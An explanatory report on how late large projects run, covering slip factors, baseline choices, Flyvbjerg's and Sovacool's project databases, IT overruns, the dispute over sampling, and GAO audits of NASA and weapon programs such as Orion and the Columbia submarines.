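# How late large projects and research programs run, and what that implies for announced technology dates

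## What schedule slippage is and how it is measured

Schedule slippage is the lateness of a project against a date set in advance. For example, a ministry approves a railway with a planned opening year, a space agency commits to a launch date, or the head of a company names the year in which a new technology will work. People who plan around such a date want to know how late similar projects usually are. Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford researcher, collects records of megaprojects, which typically cost more than a billion US dollars. In *What You Should Know about Megaprojects and Why*, Flyvbjerg (2014) summarized those records as an "iron law": "over budget, over time, over and over".

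That shows the direction of the error but not its size. Measuring the size requires choosing the date from which to count lateness, the event at which to stop counting, and the projects to include. Each choice can change the answer considerably.

### Slip and slip factor

The baseline is the approved schedule against which lateness counts. Two numbers describe how a project did against it:

- Slip = actual finish date − baseline finish date
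- Slip factor = (actual finish date − date of the plan) ÷ (baseline finish date − date of the plan)

Slip is measured in months or years. The slip factor is the actual duration divided by the planned duration, so 1.0 is on time and 2.0 means the work took twice as long as planned. It equals 1 plus the slip divided by the planned duration. Many studies report the overrun as a percentage instead, and a schedule overrun of 42% is a slip factor of 1.42.

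Schedule slippage can be measured as the time added to a plan (the slip) or as the actual duration divided by the planned duration (the factor). A one-year slip gives a factor of 1.5 on a two-year plan but only 1.1 on a ten-year plan. Someone who must pay for a stopgap until a new plant opens needs to know the slip, while someone applying past experience to a project of a different length needs the factor. *Should we build more large dams?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2014) reports both measures for 239 large dams, which took on average 44% longer than planned, or 2.3 years.

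Using the slip factor assumes that delay grows in proportion to the planned length of a project. For dams this is only roughly true. The correlations that Ansar and colleagues report imply that dams with longer planned schedules had somewhat lower slip factors. The relation is weak (a correlation of 0.23 in magnitude) and probably partly mechanical, because a planner who guesses far too low produces both a short plan and a high factor. Still, applying one average factor to plans of every length will tend to underestimate delays for the short ones.

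### The choices behind the number

A large project has several completion dates over its life. Politicians or executives mention a year in public, the business case gives a date to those who decide whether to build, the contract sets another, and revisions follow. In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) argue that the right baseline depends on the purpose of the measurement. Their subject is cost, but the same reasoning applies to schedules. They measure from the decision to build because they want to know whether decision makers had good information when they approved the project. The contract is the right baseline for judging a contractor. Their critics, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, had objected that the earlier baseline inflates overruns and had recommended the contract budget, which on average shows smaller ones.

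The earlier baseline is surely more useful to a reader who has just heard a date announced, because that reader is also near the start of the project. Even the decision to build may be too late a baseline. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that formal approval often comes long after the real decision, and that cost overruns are typically much higher when measured from the real decision.

A project looks least late when measured against the latest revision of its schedule. Rebaselining means replacing the baseline with a later one, after which the project counts as on time again. This can be legitimate, for example when a government doubles a project's scope and the old date no longer applies. *Information Technology* (2008), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for the US Congress, acknowledged valid reasons for rebaselining but warned that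 agencies can also use it to mask delays. Nextgov's *OMB needs larger role in IT project oversight, GAO says* (2008) reported that agencies had rebaselined 48% of all major federal IT projects.

If a major milestone runs six months late, NASA must "replan" the project, which leaves the baseline unchanged. It "rebaselines" a project when the estimated development cost exceeds the baseline estimate by 30% or more, or when a senior official judges that other events call for it. A project can therefore run quite late and still keep its baseline date, so the delay can be measured against that date.

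Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2019), in *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, written for a Canadian inquiry into a hydropower scheme, consider mixing baselines the most common error in forecasts from past projects. Forecasters take overruns measured from the contract and apply them to a project that is still at the business case, which makes the forecast far too low. Flyvbjerg and Budzier recommend that projects report their performance against several clearly defined baselines at once.

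The end date must be defined with the same care. Ansar and colleagues measure to full commercial operation, while Flyvbjerg and Budzier measure to the start of revenue operations. A power station with several turbines may reach those two points at different times. The average overruns are similar, at 44% and 42%, but the samples also differ, so this isn't a clean test of how much the choice of end date matters. For spacecraft, the end date is usually launch, so later delays aren't counted. NISAR, a radar satellite that NASA built with India, launched in July 2025, and the project then added two months to the spacecraft checks that precede normal operations. Launch statistics don't include that extension. Both dam studies also exclude the time before approval, including years of feasibility studies and political negotiation.

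A cancelled project has no finish date and so no measurable slip, and a project still under way has only a forecast finish date. GAO's *NASA* (2026), the 18th annual review of the agency's major projects, shows how much including such projects can affect an average. It reports a total delay of 14 years across 18 projects in development, or about nine months per project. The four that had completed development were on average 2.3 years late. Most of the others had zero delay, including some that had only just set their baselines. NASA had cancelled two of the projects listed with zero delay, a hybrid-electric aircraft demonstrator and an upgraded version of its Moon rocket.

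The 2.3-year figure is not necessarily more accurate than the nine-month one, because four projects are a very small sample and forecasts for unfinished work can err in either direction. GAO counts the Roman space telescope as seven months late in its total because NASA has committed to May 2027, but at the time of the review the project was aiming for August 2026, two months ahead of its original baseline. The safest reading of an unfinished project's delay is "at least this late so far", with the final delay still unknown.

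Samples of finished projects also leave out those whose records researchers can't get. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that well-run projects keep better records and that managers of bad ones have an interest in withholding theirs, so cost overruns are probably larger in the whole population of projects than in the data they studied. The same selection presumably affects data on delays.

### One capsule, several answers

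Orion is NASA's capsule for sending astronauts towards the Moon. Until September 2015 the agency expected its first crewed flight in 2021, according to The Planetary Society's *Orion Enters Fabrication Phase, but Possible Launch Slip Looms* (2015). That month, at the review where it commits to a cost and schedule, NASA set a baseline of April 2023 and put its chance of meeting both commitments at 70%. GAO auditors, who reported these figures the following year, judged the underlying estimates unreliable. SpacePolicyOnline's *First Crew Flight of Orion Likely to Slip Two Years to 2023* noted that the baseline was almost two years later than the previously advertised date. Official measurements of Orion's lateness start from the baseline, so they exclude this earlier delay.

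NASA also kept a more ambitious internal goal of August 2021. SpaceNews reported GAO's view that the agency had less than a 50% chance of meeting it. When August 2021 came, NASA approved a rebaseline to May 2024. The crew finally flew in April 2026, around the Moon and back. Counting in whole months from the date of each plan gives the following:

| Date taken as baseline | Plan dates from | Planned duration | Actual duration | Slip | Slip factor |
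|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal goal, August 2021 | September 2015 | 71 months | 127 months | 56 months (4.7 years) | 1.79 |
| Original baseline, April 2023 | September 2015 | 91 months | 127 months | 36 months (3.0 years) | 1.40 |
| Rebaseline, May 2024 | August 2021 | 33 months | 56 months | 23 months (1.9 years) | 1.70 |

Measured against the later baseline, Orion was 1.9 years late instead of 3.0, yet its slip factor is higher. The rebaseline set the target date 13 months later, which reduced the slip by the same amount. But it also counted the planned duration from a new start date, so the remaining 23 months of lateness are compared with a plan of 33 months instead of the original 91. A press office could use the rebaseline to quote the smaller slip, and a critic could use it to quote the higher factor, with both figures being correct.

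Orion's eventual factor, measured from the original baseline, was 1.40. If someone had known this in August 2021 and applied it to the new 33-month plan, they would have forecast June 2025, which was ten months too early. A factor measured from the start of a project may not fit a plan made near its end.

Rebaselining does not always raise the factor. NASA's Solar Electric Propulsion project, which builds thrusters for spacecraft, had an original date of December 2024, and a rebaseline in March 2022 moved it to October 2028. GAO gives the current date as January 2029, which is more than four years late by the original baseline and three months late by the new one. Measured from the rebaseline, the factor is only 1.04. If the date holds, the second plan was much better than the first, but a reader who saw only the new baseline would not know about the earlier delay.

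Orion's measured delay also depends on which event counts as completion. In 2015, NASA planned to fly Orion without a crew in late 2018, on the first launch of its new Moon rocket. That launch took place in 2022. If Orion's first flight on the new rocket counts as completion, the project finished about four years late, and more than three years before the first crewed flight.

### Mean, median and the fat tail

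Suppose that ten finished projects had these slip factors, invented for the purpose:

0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.9, 5.0

The median, or middle value, is 1.2. The mean is 1.6, and eight of the ten projects did better than that. Nearly all of the difference between the mean and the median comes from the last project. If it had taken twice as long as planned, the mean would be 1.3. If it had taken fifteen times as long, the mean would be 2.6. The median would be 1.2 in both cases.

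A distribution has a fat tail when extreme overruns are common enough to dominate the average. The mean then describes hardly any actual project, since most do better and a few do much worse. It is also unstable, because the next project to finish may overrun by more than any before it and raise the mean. A small sample with no extreme overruns will therefore usually look too good. A treasury that funds a hundred projects still needs the mean, because it pays for the extreme overruns too. Someone waiting for a single result is better served by the median and the chance of a very long delay.

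It is not fully settled how fat the tail of schedule overruns is. In Flyvbjerg and Budzier's data on hydropower dams, the median schedule overrun is 27% and the mean 42%, with a range from 29% early to 402% late. Ansar and colleagues call the schedule tail of the dams they studied fat, but less so than the cost tail. A rough check on Flyvbjerg and Budzier's figures supports this. Removing the dam with the worst cost overrun lowers the mean cost overrun from 96% to about 77%, while removing the one with the worst schedule overrun moves the mean schedule overrun by less than two percentage points. By the strict definition, dam costs have a fat tail, while dam schedules look more like a lopsided distribution with some very bad cases.

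Schedule overruns also have a thinner tail than cost overruns in other kinds of project. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) reports this pattern for nuclear projects, a fifth of which took more than twice as long as planned. For software, *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) cites an earlier analysis in which the ratio of actual to estimated schedule followed a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the ratios form a bell curve. The mean of such a distribution lies above the median and long delays do occur, but extremes are rarer than in the power law that the 2022 paper reports for IT costs. The paper also recommends looking at the largest overrun in a sample when testing for a fat tail, which is sensible because a mean or median can hide it.

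These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing which projects they come from. A reference class is a set of finished projects similar enough to a new one to forecast from. Ansar and colleagues say it should be large enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison. Reference class forecasting uses the outcomes in that set to estimate how late the new project is likely to be, so the set has to share the new project's baseline and finish line as well as its subject.

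## Databases of infrastructure, energy and IT projects

Most of the slip factors people quote for large projects come from a few databases of past projects. The researchers who built these databases started with cost and have published far more about budgets than about dates, so a figure offered as proof that projects run late is often a cost figure.

### Flyvbjerg's database

Flyvbjerg and his Oxford colleagues have the largest collection of project data. In *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026) describe it as covering more than 16,000 projects of 23 types, from housing and roads to defence and nuclear waste stores. They took their figures from project owners' accounts and from public documents such as auditors' reports and academic research. They accepted only written records and excluded interviews, questionnaires and newspaper articles. They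 measure performance from the final investment decision until the project goes live.

Some projects lack some figures, but the researchers could compare cost on a like-for-like basis for 11,011 projects, nearly half of them IT projects. They ranked the 23 project types on cost alone, with solar power at the top and nuclear waste storage at the bottom.

The best-known numbers from the database are shares of projects that met their targets. In a 2023 book, Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner reported that 91.5% of projects went over budget, over schedule or both, according to strategy+business' review of the book, *Why do large projects go over budget?*. By July 2026 the database had passed 22,000 projects. On a podcast summarized in the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026), Budzier said that half of the projects came in on budget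 or better, 8% met both budget and schedule, and 0.5% met budget, schedule and promised benefits.

The 8% are the projects that met both the schedule and the budget. Another 42% met the budget but finished late. The remaining half went over budget, and the published shares don't separate those into on-time and late projects. The share of all projects that finished on time could therefore be anywhere from 8% to 58%.

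A narrower set of figures suggests that the share of projects finished on time or early is well above 8%, at least outside IT. Flyvbjerg and Budzier's Muskrat Falls report gives the share of late projects for ten types of transport and energy project. Weighted by the number of projects of each type, about 73% were late, so a little over a quarter finished on time or early.

Flyvbjerg's earlier estimate, in the Cato Institute's *Megaprojects*, was that one megaproject in a thousand succeeds. He estimated that one in ten met its budget, one in ten its schedule and one in ten its promised benefits, and multiplied the three rates. This assumes that meeting one target makes a project no more likely to meet the others, which is hard to believe. The newer count gives one success in 200, but it includes many projects far smaller than a megaproject, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable.

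The averages by project type are more useful than these shares for judging an announced date. In Flyvbjerg and Budzier's figures, nuclear power plants took on average 65% longer than planned, railways 48%, hydroelectric dams 42% and roads 20%, while solar farms on average finished on schedule. The samples for mines and for oil and gas projects were too small to analyze schedules.

The 20% average schedule overrun for roads is much less certain than its sample size suggests, because the report's transport averages are hard to reconcile. Weighting the four transport types by their listed project counts gives a mean overrun of about 26%, but elsewhere the report gives a mean of 42% for transport projects outside Canada. These figures can both be right only if the listed counts include many projects without schedule data. The dam count does include such projects, since only 249 of the 274 dams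 have a schedule result. But to reach 42%, roughly three quarters of the transport projects with schedule data would have to be railways. The averages for roads, bridges and tunnels would then rest on a total of about a hundred projects, although the table lists 963 roads alone. Otherwise, one of the tables contains a mistake.

### Dams and power plants

The dam figures are better documented. Ansar and colleagues included every large dam for which they could find valid cost and schedule data. They found 245 dams in 65 countries, built between 1934 and 2007, and had usable schedules for 239. The documents came from lenders such as the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank, from the World Commission on Dams, and from American agencies including the Army Corps of Engineers and the Tennessee Valley Authority. They call the sample representative, but it covers about half a percent of the world's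 45,000 large dams, and those dams were selected because they had good records.

Eight in ten of these dams were late. The mean overrun was 44%, and the median was 27%, or 1.7 years. Dams in South Asia took 83% longer than planned on average. North America was the most punctual region, with an average overrun of 27%. Schedule estimates did not improve over the seven decades, and Flyvbjerg and Budzier's later, larger sample shows the same flat trend. In that sample, the 19 Canadian dams were 13% late on average, compared with 43% for dams elsewhere.

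Ansar and colleagues also looked for characteristics that predict a late dam. After allowing for income and dam size, they found larger schedule overruns in democracies than in autocracies. But when they modelled actual construction time, the political system made no significant difference. Democracies had announced shorter schedules for work that took about as long. At least some of the variation in slip factors therefore comes from the planned schedule, and a country can appear worse at building dams because its governments announce earlier completion dates.

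Lateness and overspending are only weakly related in Ansar and colleagues' data, with a correlation of 0.17, computed on the inverse of each ratio to reduce the influence of extreme cases. Flyvbjerg and Budzier classed 10% of their dams as extreme cases on cost and 6% as extreme on schedule, but only 2% as extreme on both. The cost overrun for a type of project is therefore a poor stand-in for its delay.

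With power plants, it is especially easy to mistake a cost overrun for a schedule overrun. Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent (2014), in *Risk, innovation, electricity infrastructure and construction cost overruns*, studied cost and time overruns in 401 electricity projects built in 57 countries between 1936 and 2014. The figure most often cited from this work is a mean cost overrun of 66.3% for all the projects together, which Sovacool and colleagues repeat in a companion article. That figure is close to the 65% schedule overrun for nuclear plants.

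The 2014 study treated delay mainly as a possible explanation for cost and tested, among other things, whether longer projects ran further over budget. Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects* reports that they did for dams, nuclear plants and transmission lines, but that the link was much weaker for wind farms and plants that burn fuel.

In 2025 Sovacool and new co-authors published a larger study of 662 projects. It added newer technologies such as hydrogen production and carbon capture, and Boston University, where Sovacool works, described the dataset as original. pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025) gives the minimum sizes as more than one megawatt for a power plant, 10 km for a transmission line and 1,000 tons of carbon dioxide for a capture system. These thresholds are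 low, so the sample includes many projects that cost far less than a billion dollars.

The average project in the database was nearly two years late and 40% over budget, according to CFO Brew's *Energy infrastructure is taking too long and is too expensive* (2025). A delay in years is hard to interpret without the planned durations. The projects were budgeted at $812 billion in total and cost $1.358 trillion, or 67% more. This exceeds the 40% average presumably because the biggest projects had the largest percentage overruns.

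The new study found a link between delay and cost, mainly among the most delayed projects. Day, writing for Air Quality News, reports that cost overruns jumped among projects delayed by more than 87.5%, a slip factor of about 1.9. This is reasonably consistent with the dam data, where moderate lateness was only weakly related to overspending.

### IT projects

*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) compared plans and results for 1,471 IT projects. The mean cost overrun was 27%, which is modest compared with dams or nuclear plants. But the paper classed one project in six as a black swan. On average, these projects cost three times their budgets and took nearly 70% longer than planned. Readers often take this to mean that one IT project in six is extremely late.

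The full breakdown gives a different impression. Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Double Whammy*, analyzed the same number of projects and defined black swans by cost alone, as projects that overran their budgets by more than 48%. The mean overruns were as follows:

| Group | Cost overrun | Schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|
| All projects | 27% | 55% |
| Projects over budget | 70% | 60% |
| Black swans | 197% | 68% |

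Cost overruns were seven times as large among the black swans as in the whole sample, while schedule overruns were only slightly larger. The other five sixths of projects must have been about 52% late on average. The IT study therefore found a fat tail in cost, but lateness was fairly uniform and had little to do with whether a project was in that tail. The study doesn't show how many projects had extremely long delays, because it didn't sort them by delay.

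The researchers asked roughly 200 private organizations for data, and the 20 that took part contributed 142 projects. Another 149 came from the reports of American and British government auditors, who probably look harder at projects in trouble. The other 1,180, about 80% of the sample, came from forms that US federal agencies file with the White House budget office. These forms didn't always show whether a project had finished, so the researchers counted it as finished once it had spent at least 90% of its budget. This rule is sensible for studying cost but weaker for studying dates, since a project can spend nearly all its money and still be some way from working.

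The summary of *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012), a related analysis of 1,355 public-sector projects, reports that the typical project took 24% longer than planned. In the paper's breakdown, that figure is the median for "normal" projects, which make up only 31% of the sample. Black swans, this time defined as projects more than 25% over budget, make up 18% and had a median schedule overrun of 41%. The paper gives no schedule result for the other 51%, whose budgets had shrunk by 75% on average.

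Before these studies, the usual source on late software was the Standish Group, a consultancy that surveyed IT managers for its *Chaos* reports. The schedule overruns it published, as listed in Budzier and Flyvbjerg's 2013 review, fell from an initial 222% to 131% in 1996, 79% in 1998 and 63% in 2000, then stayed between 71% and 84% through 2010. If these figures were sound, software managers would have cut their average delay by more than two thirds in about six years and then stopped improving.

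The Norwegian software researchers Magne Jørgensen and Kjetil Moløkken-Østvold were among the academics who disputed the Standish figures. Budzier and Flyvbjerg report that critics faulted Standish for using a sample that leaned towards failures, not explaining how it collected the data, and sorting projects into biased categories of successful, challenged and failed. Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold reviewed ten surveys of software estimation published between 1984 and 2002 and found a mean schedule overrun of 22%. Between 60% and 70% of projects overran, and about 10% came in under their estimates.

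Different definitions explain a small part of the gap between 222% and 22%. Standish's figure covers only projects that overran, while the 22% includes projects that were on time or early. If about 65% of projects overran and the average for all of them was 22%, the late ones overran by about a third, or slightly more if early finishes pulled the average down, which is still far below 222%.

Other studies in the same review widen the range. In one large collection of software measurements, projects finished 8% early on average. A survey of IT auditors put the mean overrun at 22% for ordinary projects and 133% for "escalated" ones, meaning troubled projects that kept going. In Moløkken-Østvold's own interviews with project managers, the mean was 25% and the median 9%. Managers have a reason to remember their own recent projects favorably, while forms filed with a budget office don't depend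 on memory, which is one reason to take the 55% seriously even though it comes mostly from one government. The Standish figures shouldn't be used at all, but a slip factor between 1.2 and 1.6 seems fair for the average IT project.

### The schedule figures together

The transport and energy rows below come from Flyvbjerg and Budzier's Muskrat Falls report, except for the row on large dams of all kinds, which comes from Ansar and colleagues. The share of nuclear projects above 2.0 comes from *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage*, whose sample may differ. The counts of transport and non-dam energy projects may include some projects without schedule data.

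| Project type | Projects | Baseline | Slip factor | Share late, and tail where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 191 | Decision to build | Mean 1.65 | 93% late; about 20% above 2.0 |
| IT, mostly US federal | 1,471 | Go-ahead decision | Mean 1.55 | Mean 1.68 among the 17% worst on cost |
| Rail | 308 | Decision to build | Mean 1.48 | 80% late |
| Large dams of all kinds | 239 | Approval by financiers and decision makers | Mean 1.44, median 1.27 | 80% late |
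| Hydroelectric dams | 249 | Decision to build | Mean 1.42, median 1.27 | 80% late; 6% at 2.27 or more; highest 5.02 |
| Coal, gas, oil and diesel power | 124 | Decision to build | Mean 1.36 | 76% late |
| Public-sector IT, "normal" projects | About 420 | Initial estimate | Median 1.24 | Median 1.41 among black swans |
| Bridges | 51 | Decision to build | Mean 1.23 | 74% late |
| Tunnels | 56 | Decision to build | Mean 1.22 | 50% late |
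| Wind power | 53 | Decision to build | Mean 1.22 | 64% late |
| Software, ten surveys | Varies | Original estimate | Mean 1.22 | 60–70% over estimate |
| Roads | 963 | Decision to build | Mean 1.20 | 71% late |
| Transmission lines | 50 | Decision to build | Mean 1.08 | 12% late |
| Solar power | 39 | Decision to build | Mean 1.00 | 22% late |

Most of these figures are means. For dams, where both the mean and the median are available, the median is much lower. The same is probably true of the other project types, so 1.65 is not the most likely outcome for a single nuclear plant.

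Only 12% of transmission lines were late, yet the average schedule overrun across all of them was 8%. The late lines must therefore have taken at least about two thirds longer than planned on average. Lateness was more common among roads, but the average late road may have taken only about 28% longer than planned, if few of the others were early.

### Why solar farms slip so little

Flyvbjerg and his co-authors attribute the good record of solar and wind power to modularity. A module is a unit whose parts depend heavily on one another and only loosely on anything outside it. Solar cells, for example, are modules that combine into panels, panels into arrays, and arrays into solar farms, with the same design rules at every level. In their 2026 paper, Flyvbjerg and colleagues call such a building block a "modular native" because it is modular from its conception. The opposite is a bespoke project,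 which engineers design for one site, as they do most dams and nuclear plants.

Modularity could protect a schedule in several ways. A fault in one module stays there, so a crew can replace a bad panel while everyone else keeps working. In a nuclear plant, a faulty component may stop work on several others that depend on it. Repetition also lets crews get faster within a single project. It should make the plan more accurate too, because after installing the first thousand panels the manager knows fairly well how long the next thousand will take. Someone building a unique plant has no such record until the work is nearly over.

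The statistical test of this theory concerns cost. Flyvbjerg and colleagues wanted to score every project type by its degree of modularity, but compared only two groups, modular natives and everything else. They concluded that cost risk is finite for modular natives and infinite for the rest. "Infinite" means that the tail of the distribution is so fat that the average may never settle, however many projects are added. They did not show the same for schedules in that paper, and the schedule figures fit the theory less well.

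Solar farms slip least. Wind farms have a mean slip factor of 1.22, about the same as tunnels and bridges, and nearly two thirds of them were late, although they rank third best of the 23 types on cost. The turbines are as repetitive as the theory requires, but a wind farm also needs foundations, heavy cranes and a grid connection, and any of these could delay the opening. This is a guess, because the published averages don't break down the causes of delay. Transmission lines, which repeat the same tower many times, do better than wind farms on schedule.

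Solar farms are also usually smaller and quicker to build than dams, which leaves less time for anything to go wrong. This effect is hard to separate from modularity, but some evidence suggests that size isn't the whole explanation. According to Grist, Sovacool's 2014 study found that larger solar and wind projects had smaller cost overruns than small ones. If small size protected solar farms, the larger ones should have done worse. The study also found that nuclear plants overran whatever their size, and that larger projects had larger overruns only among dams. However, the 2025 study found a higher risk of cost escalation above 1,561 megawatts for energy projects in general. Both results are about cost, so the question remains open for schedules.

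### English roads and the dispute over the data

*Project delivery performance* (Chapman, 2024) poses the most serious challenge to this picture of routine overruns. It covers all 138 major road schemes that England's highways agency completed between 2001 and 2016, so the sample isn't limited to projects that kept good records. The median cost overrun was 2.4% and the mean was 10.4%, measured from the final investment decision. Of the 11 schemes with the highest forecast costs, ten came in below forecast.

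The record also improved. The median overrun was 11.5% among schemes that started construction in 2007 or earlier and −6% among later ones. The share that met their budgets rose from 28% to 74%. Chapman thinks the most likely reason is that the agency changed how it estimated costs, approved schemes and managed contractors after official criticism around 2007. The financial crisis arrived at about the same time, and he concedes that its effect is difficult to judge. Still, this well-documented improvement is evidence against the claim that forecasts never get better.

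Chapman's results concern cost and benefits. He reports a median construction time of 22 months but not how long construction was meant to take, so his study can't show that English roads opened on time. The study also starts at the investment decision, which comes after about two years of choosing a route and another one to three years of legal process. The wait from the first announcement includes those years and any delay in them.

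Chapman also objects that Flyvbjerg's group does not publish its list of projects, so outsiders can't check which ones are in it. Chapman released his own data as the *English Road Major Schemes 2001 to 2016 dataset* (2024). The complaint has some official support. The British government commissioned an analysis of cost and schedule overruns from Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy that Budzier runs, and then had others review it. In the government's *Peer review of optimism bias research report*, the reviewers approved of the general method but could not replicate the analysis because the data were confidential.

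A more bitter argument began in 2018, when Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, two construction researchers in Australia, accused Flyvbjerg of spreading "fake news" about transport projects. They objected to his use of an early baseline, his sampling of projects, and his view that planners understate costs through bias or deceit. They argued that ordinary error and changes of scope could explain much of the difference between estimated and final costs. Flyvbjerg and more than a dozen co-authors replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, accusing the two critics of mixing incompatible baselines, relying on selectively sampled data with the extreme cases removed, and mistaking a systematic pattern for random error.

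The exchange was about cost, but the same points apply to schedules. Flyvbjerg's side has the better argument about which baseline to use for judging how much to trust an early date, because the contract comes too late for that purpose.

The objection to how the projects were sampled is much stronger. Nobody drew them at random, and Flyvbjerg has acknowledged that such samples often don't represent the population. He argues that good record-keeping makes the samples look better than the population. That is plausible for data from project owners, but samples taken from auditors' reports could well look worse than the population.

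The group's own figures for roads are a reason for doubt. The mean cost overrun fell from 24% in 2019, when the sample had 963 roads, to 15% in 2026, when it had 2,086. If the second sample contains the first, the added roads overran by about 7% on average, which is below Chapman's 10.4%. At least for roads, the early sample appears to have been worse than the population rather than better. The averages for nuclear power and rail barely changed over the same years, so the problem may not be general. But the road figures show how far an average can move when projects are added, and the schedule averages come from smaller samples than the cost averages.

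For most types of project, the data support Flyvbjerg's argument that random error doesn't explain delays. If planners made honest and random mistakes, about as many projects should finish early as late, but 80% of dams and 93% of nuclear plants were late. A weaker version of the error explanation is still consistent with these figures. Far more things can delay a project than speed it up, so a planner who assumes that nothing will go wrong will usually be late without intending to deceive. Solar farms and transmission lines also show that lateness isn't universal. Overrun figures alone can't distinguish between optimism, deception and other causes.

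Secrecy remains the hardest problem to get around. Sovacool's team assembled its data separately and also found nuclear power the worst for cost and solar among the best, so the broad ranking is probably not an artefact of one group's data. There is much less independent confirmation of the size of schedule overruns. The averages for roads and tunnels deserve the least confidence and the dam figures the most, because for dams Ansar and colleagues name the institutions whose documents they used and report the baseline, the median and the spread.

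## Audits of United States weapon and space programs

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) names most of the programs it audits and publishes their dates, so secrecy is much less of a problem with American weapons and spacecraft. It has published an annual review of the Defense Department's most expensive weapon programs since 2003 and one of NASA's major projects since 2009. For each review, the auditors collect cost and schedule data from the agency, send questionnaires to the program offices, interview officials and compare the answers with program documents.

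GAO selects programs for its audits by cost. A NASA project qualifies if its estimated life-cycle cost is above $250 million. A weapon program counts as a major defense acquisition program if the Defense Department expects to spend more than $1 billion on research, development and testing, or more than $4.5 billion on procurement, in 2024 dollars. Poor record-keeping doesn't exclude a program, whereas Flyvbjerg's and Sovacool's teams could only use projects whose documents they could get. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) also continued to compare restructured programs with their original cost and schedule estimates.

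GAO leaves out classified programs and some others whose details are sensitive. It also leaves out the Missile Defense System, which has no long-term baselines against which to measure delays.

A bigger difficulty is that each review covers only the programs in the portfolio that year. Late programs stay in the portfolio longer than punctual ones, so any single year's list contains too many of them. But the list also includes new programs that have had no time to fall behind, which lowers the average delay. There is no reason to expect these two biases to cancel out. A better measure would follow all the programs that set a baseline in the same year until each one ends.

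### Total durations and delays

The 2026 weapons review covers 104 programs, on which the Defense Department plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion. GAO reports the time from program start to initial operational capability for the 75 that are major defense acquisition programs. Initial operational capability is the point at which a first military unit can use and maintain the new system.

| Status | Programs | Average time from start to initial operational capability |
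|---|---|---|
| Reached it | 43 | 132 months (11.0 years) |
| Not yet reached it, with a public date | 17 | 149 months expected (12.4 years) |
| No date, or a classified one | 15 | Unknown |

These figures are total durations, so a program that was planned to take 12 years and takes 12 years is on time. In July 2026, an Army Times headline mistakenly described weapon programs as "12 years behind schedule". MeriTalk, a government technology news site, correctly described the same finding as the average time needed to deliver a capability.

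The 12-year figure also seems to cover only unfinished programs. The 17 unfinished programs average 12.4 years, while all 60 programs in the first two rows of the table average 11.4.

The expected duration for those 17 is probably too low, because GAO considers more delays likely. The average also excludes six programs that have not set a new date, most of them because extensive delays have forced them to draw up new baselines, so their delays don't raise it. If the six eventually took 15 years each, including them would raise the expected average from 149 months to 157.

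Programs also define initial operational capability differently. Some use the date when the first unit receives its equipment, and others use the date when a required set of assets is available. The Air Force declared initial operational capability for its KC-46A tanker aircraft in October 2024, but the program has not yet delivered the required assets, so GAO lists it among the programs without a new date.

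### The slip factor for weapons

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment* (2020) compared current schedules with the first approved baselines. It found that the time needed to deliver an initial capability had grown by 30% (a slip factor of 1.3), an average delay of more than two years.

GAO also reported that the same schedules lengthened by just over one month on average, or 1%, between 2018 and 2019. The annual change is useful for judging whether the past year went well, but on its own it makes weapon programs look nearly on time. A person deciding how far to trust a new program's date needs the cumulative figure.

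In June 2024 GAO reported that programs that had delivered took 11 years on average instead of eight, a slip factor of about 1.4. Both durations are rounded, so the true factor could be between about 1.2 and 1.5. Finished programs would be expected to show a higher factor, since unfinished ones can still slip further, but the rounding is too coarse to confirm a difference from the 2020 figure.

The 43 programs that had delivered by the 2026 review also took 11 years on average. If their original plans averaged about eight years too, they were roughly three years late, a quarter of the delay in the Army Times headline.

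A factor of 1.3 or 1.4 is slightly lower than the averages for large dams (1.44) and railways (1.48), which is surprising for systems that often depend on new technology. The comparison is rough because GAO's 2024 figure divides one average by another, which gives long programs more weight, while the dam figure averages each dam's overrun.

Cancellation also matters, because the factor for delivered programs excludes those that never delivered. The 2026 review describes three programs that the Defense Department had terminated or was considering terminating:

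- The M-10 Booker, an Army combat vehicle, had spent more than seven years in development.
- The Constellation frigate had spent more than five. The Navy cut the order from 20 ships to two, and even those two remained under review.
- A new ground control system for GPS satellites had spent more than 13 years and $7 billion. In late 2025 the Air Force's head of acquisition recommended cancelling it, and the decision was pending in March 2026.

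GAO attributes all three cases to development problems that had greatly extended the programs' schedules. The GPS system had already been in development longer than the average delivered program takes in total. If the department cancels it, its delay will never enter that average. The dam and railway figures also omit abandoned projects, so a fair comparison depends on how often each type of project is cancelled, which the averages don't show.

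### Late milestones and unchanged final dates

A weapon program can be running late without any change to its final date. Most programs complete the design, build and test the system, decide on full production and then equip the first unit, in that order. If testing starts a year late and the final date stays the same, the later steps have a year less. Eventually the program office must either skip some work or announce a delay, and the announcement may come years after the trouble began.

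The official count of delayed programs can fall while the programs get later. In 2025 GAO reported that six programs had postponed initial operational capability by more than 12 months. In 2026 it found only two with a delay of about that size. But another eight had kept their delivery dates while postponing events that normally come before initial operational capability, such as operational testing, production readiness reviews or the decision to begin full-rate production. GAO concluded that those delivery dates were doubtful and that the 12-year average would probably rise.

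The official date for initial operational capability of the Columbia class of ballistic missile submarines is six months later than first planned, but the program estimates that the lead submarine will be delivered at least 18 months after its contracted date. Unless the shipyard catches up, the Navy must shorten the planned period between delivery and operational use by at least 12 months or move the official date again.

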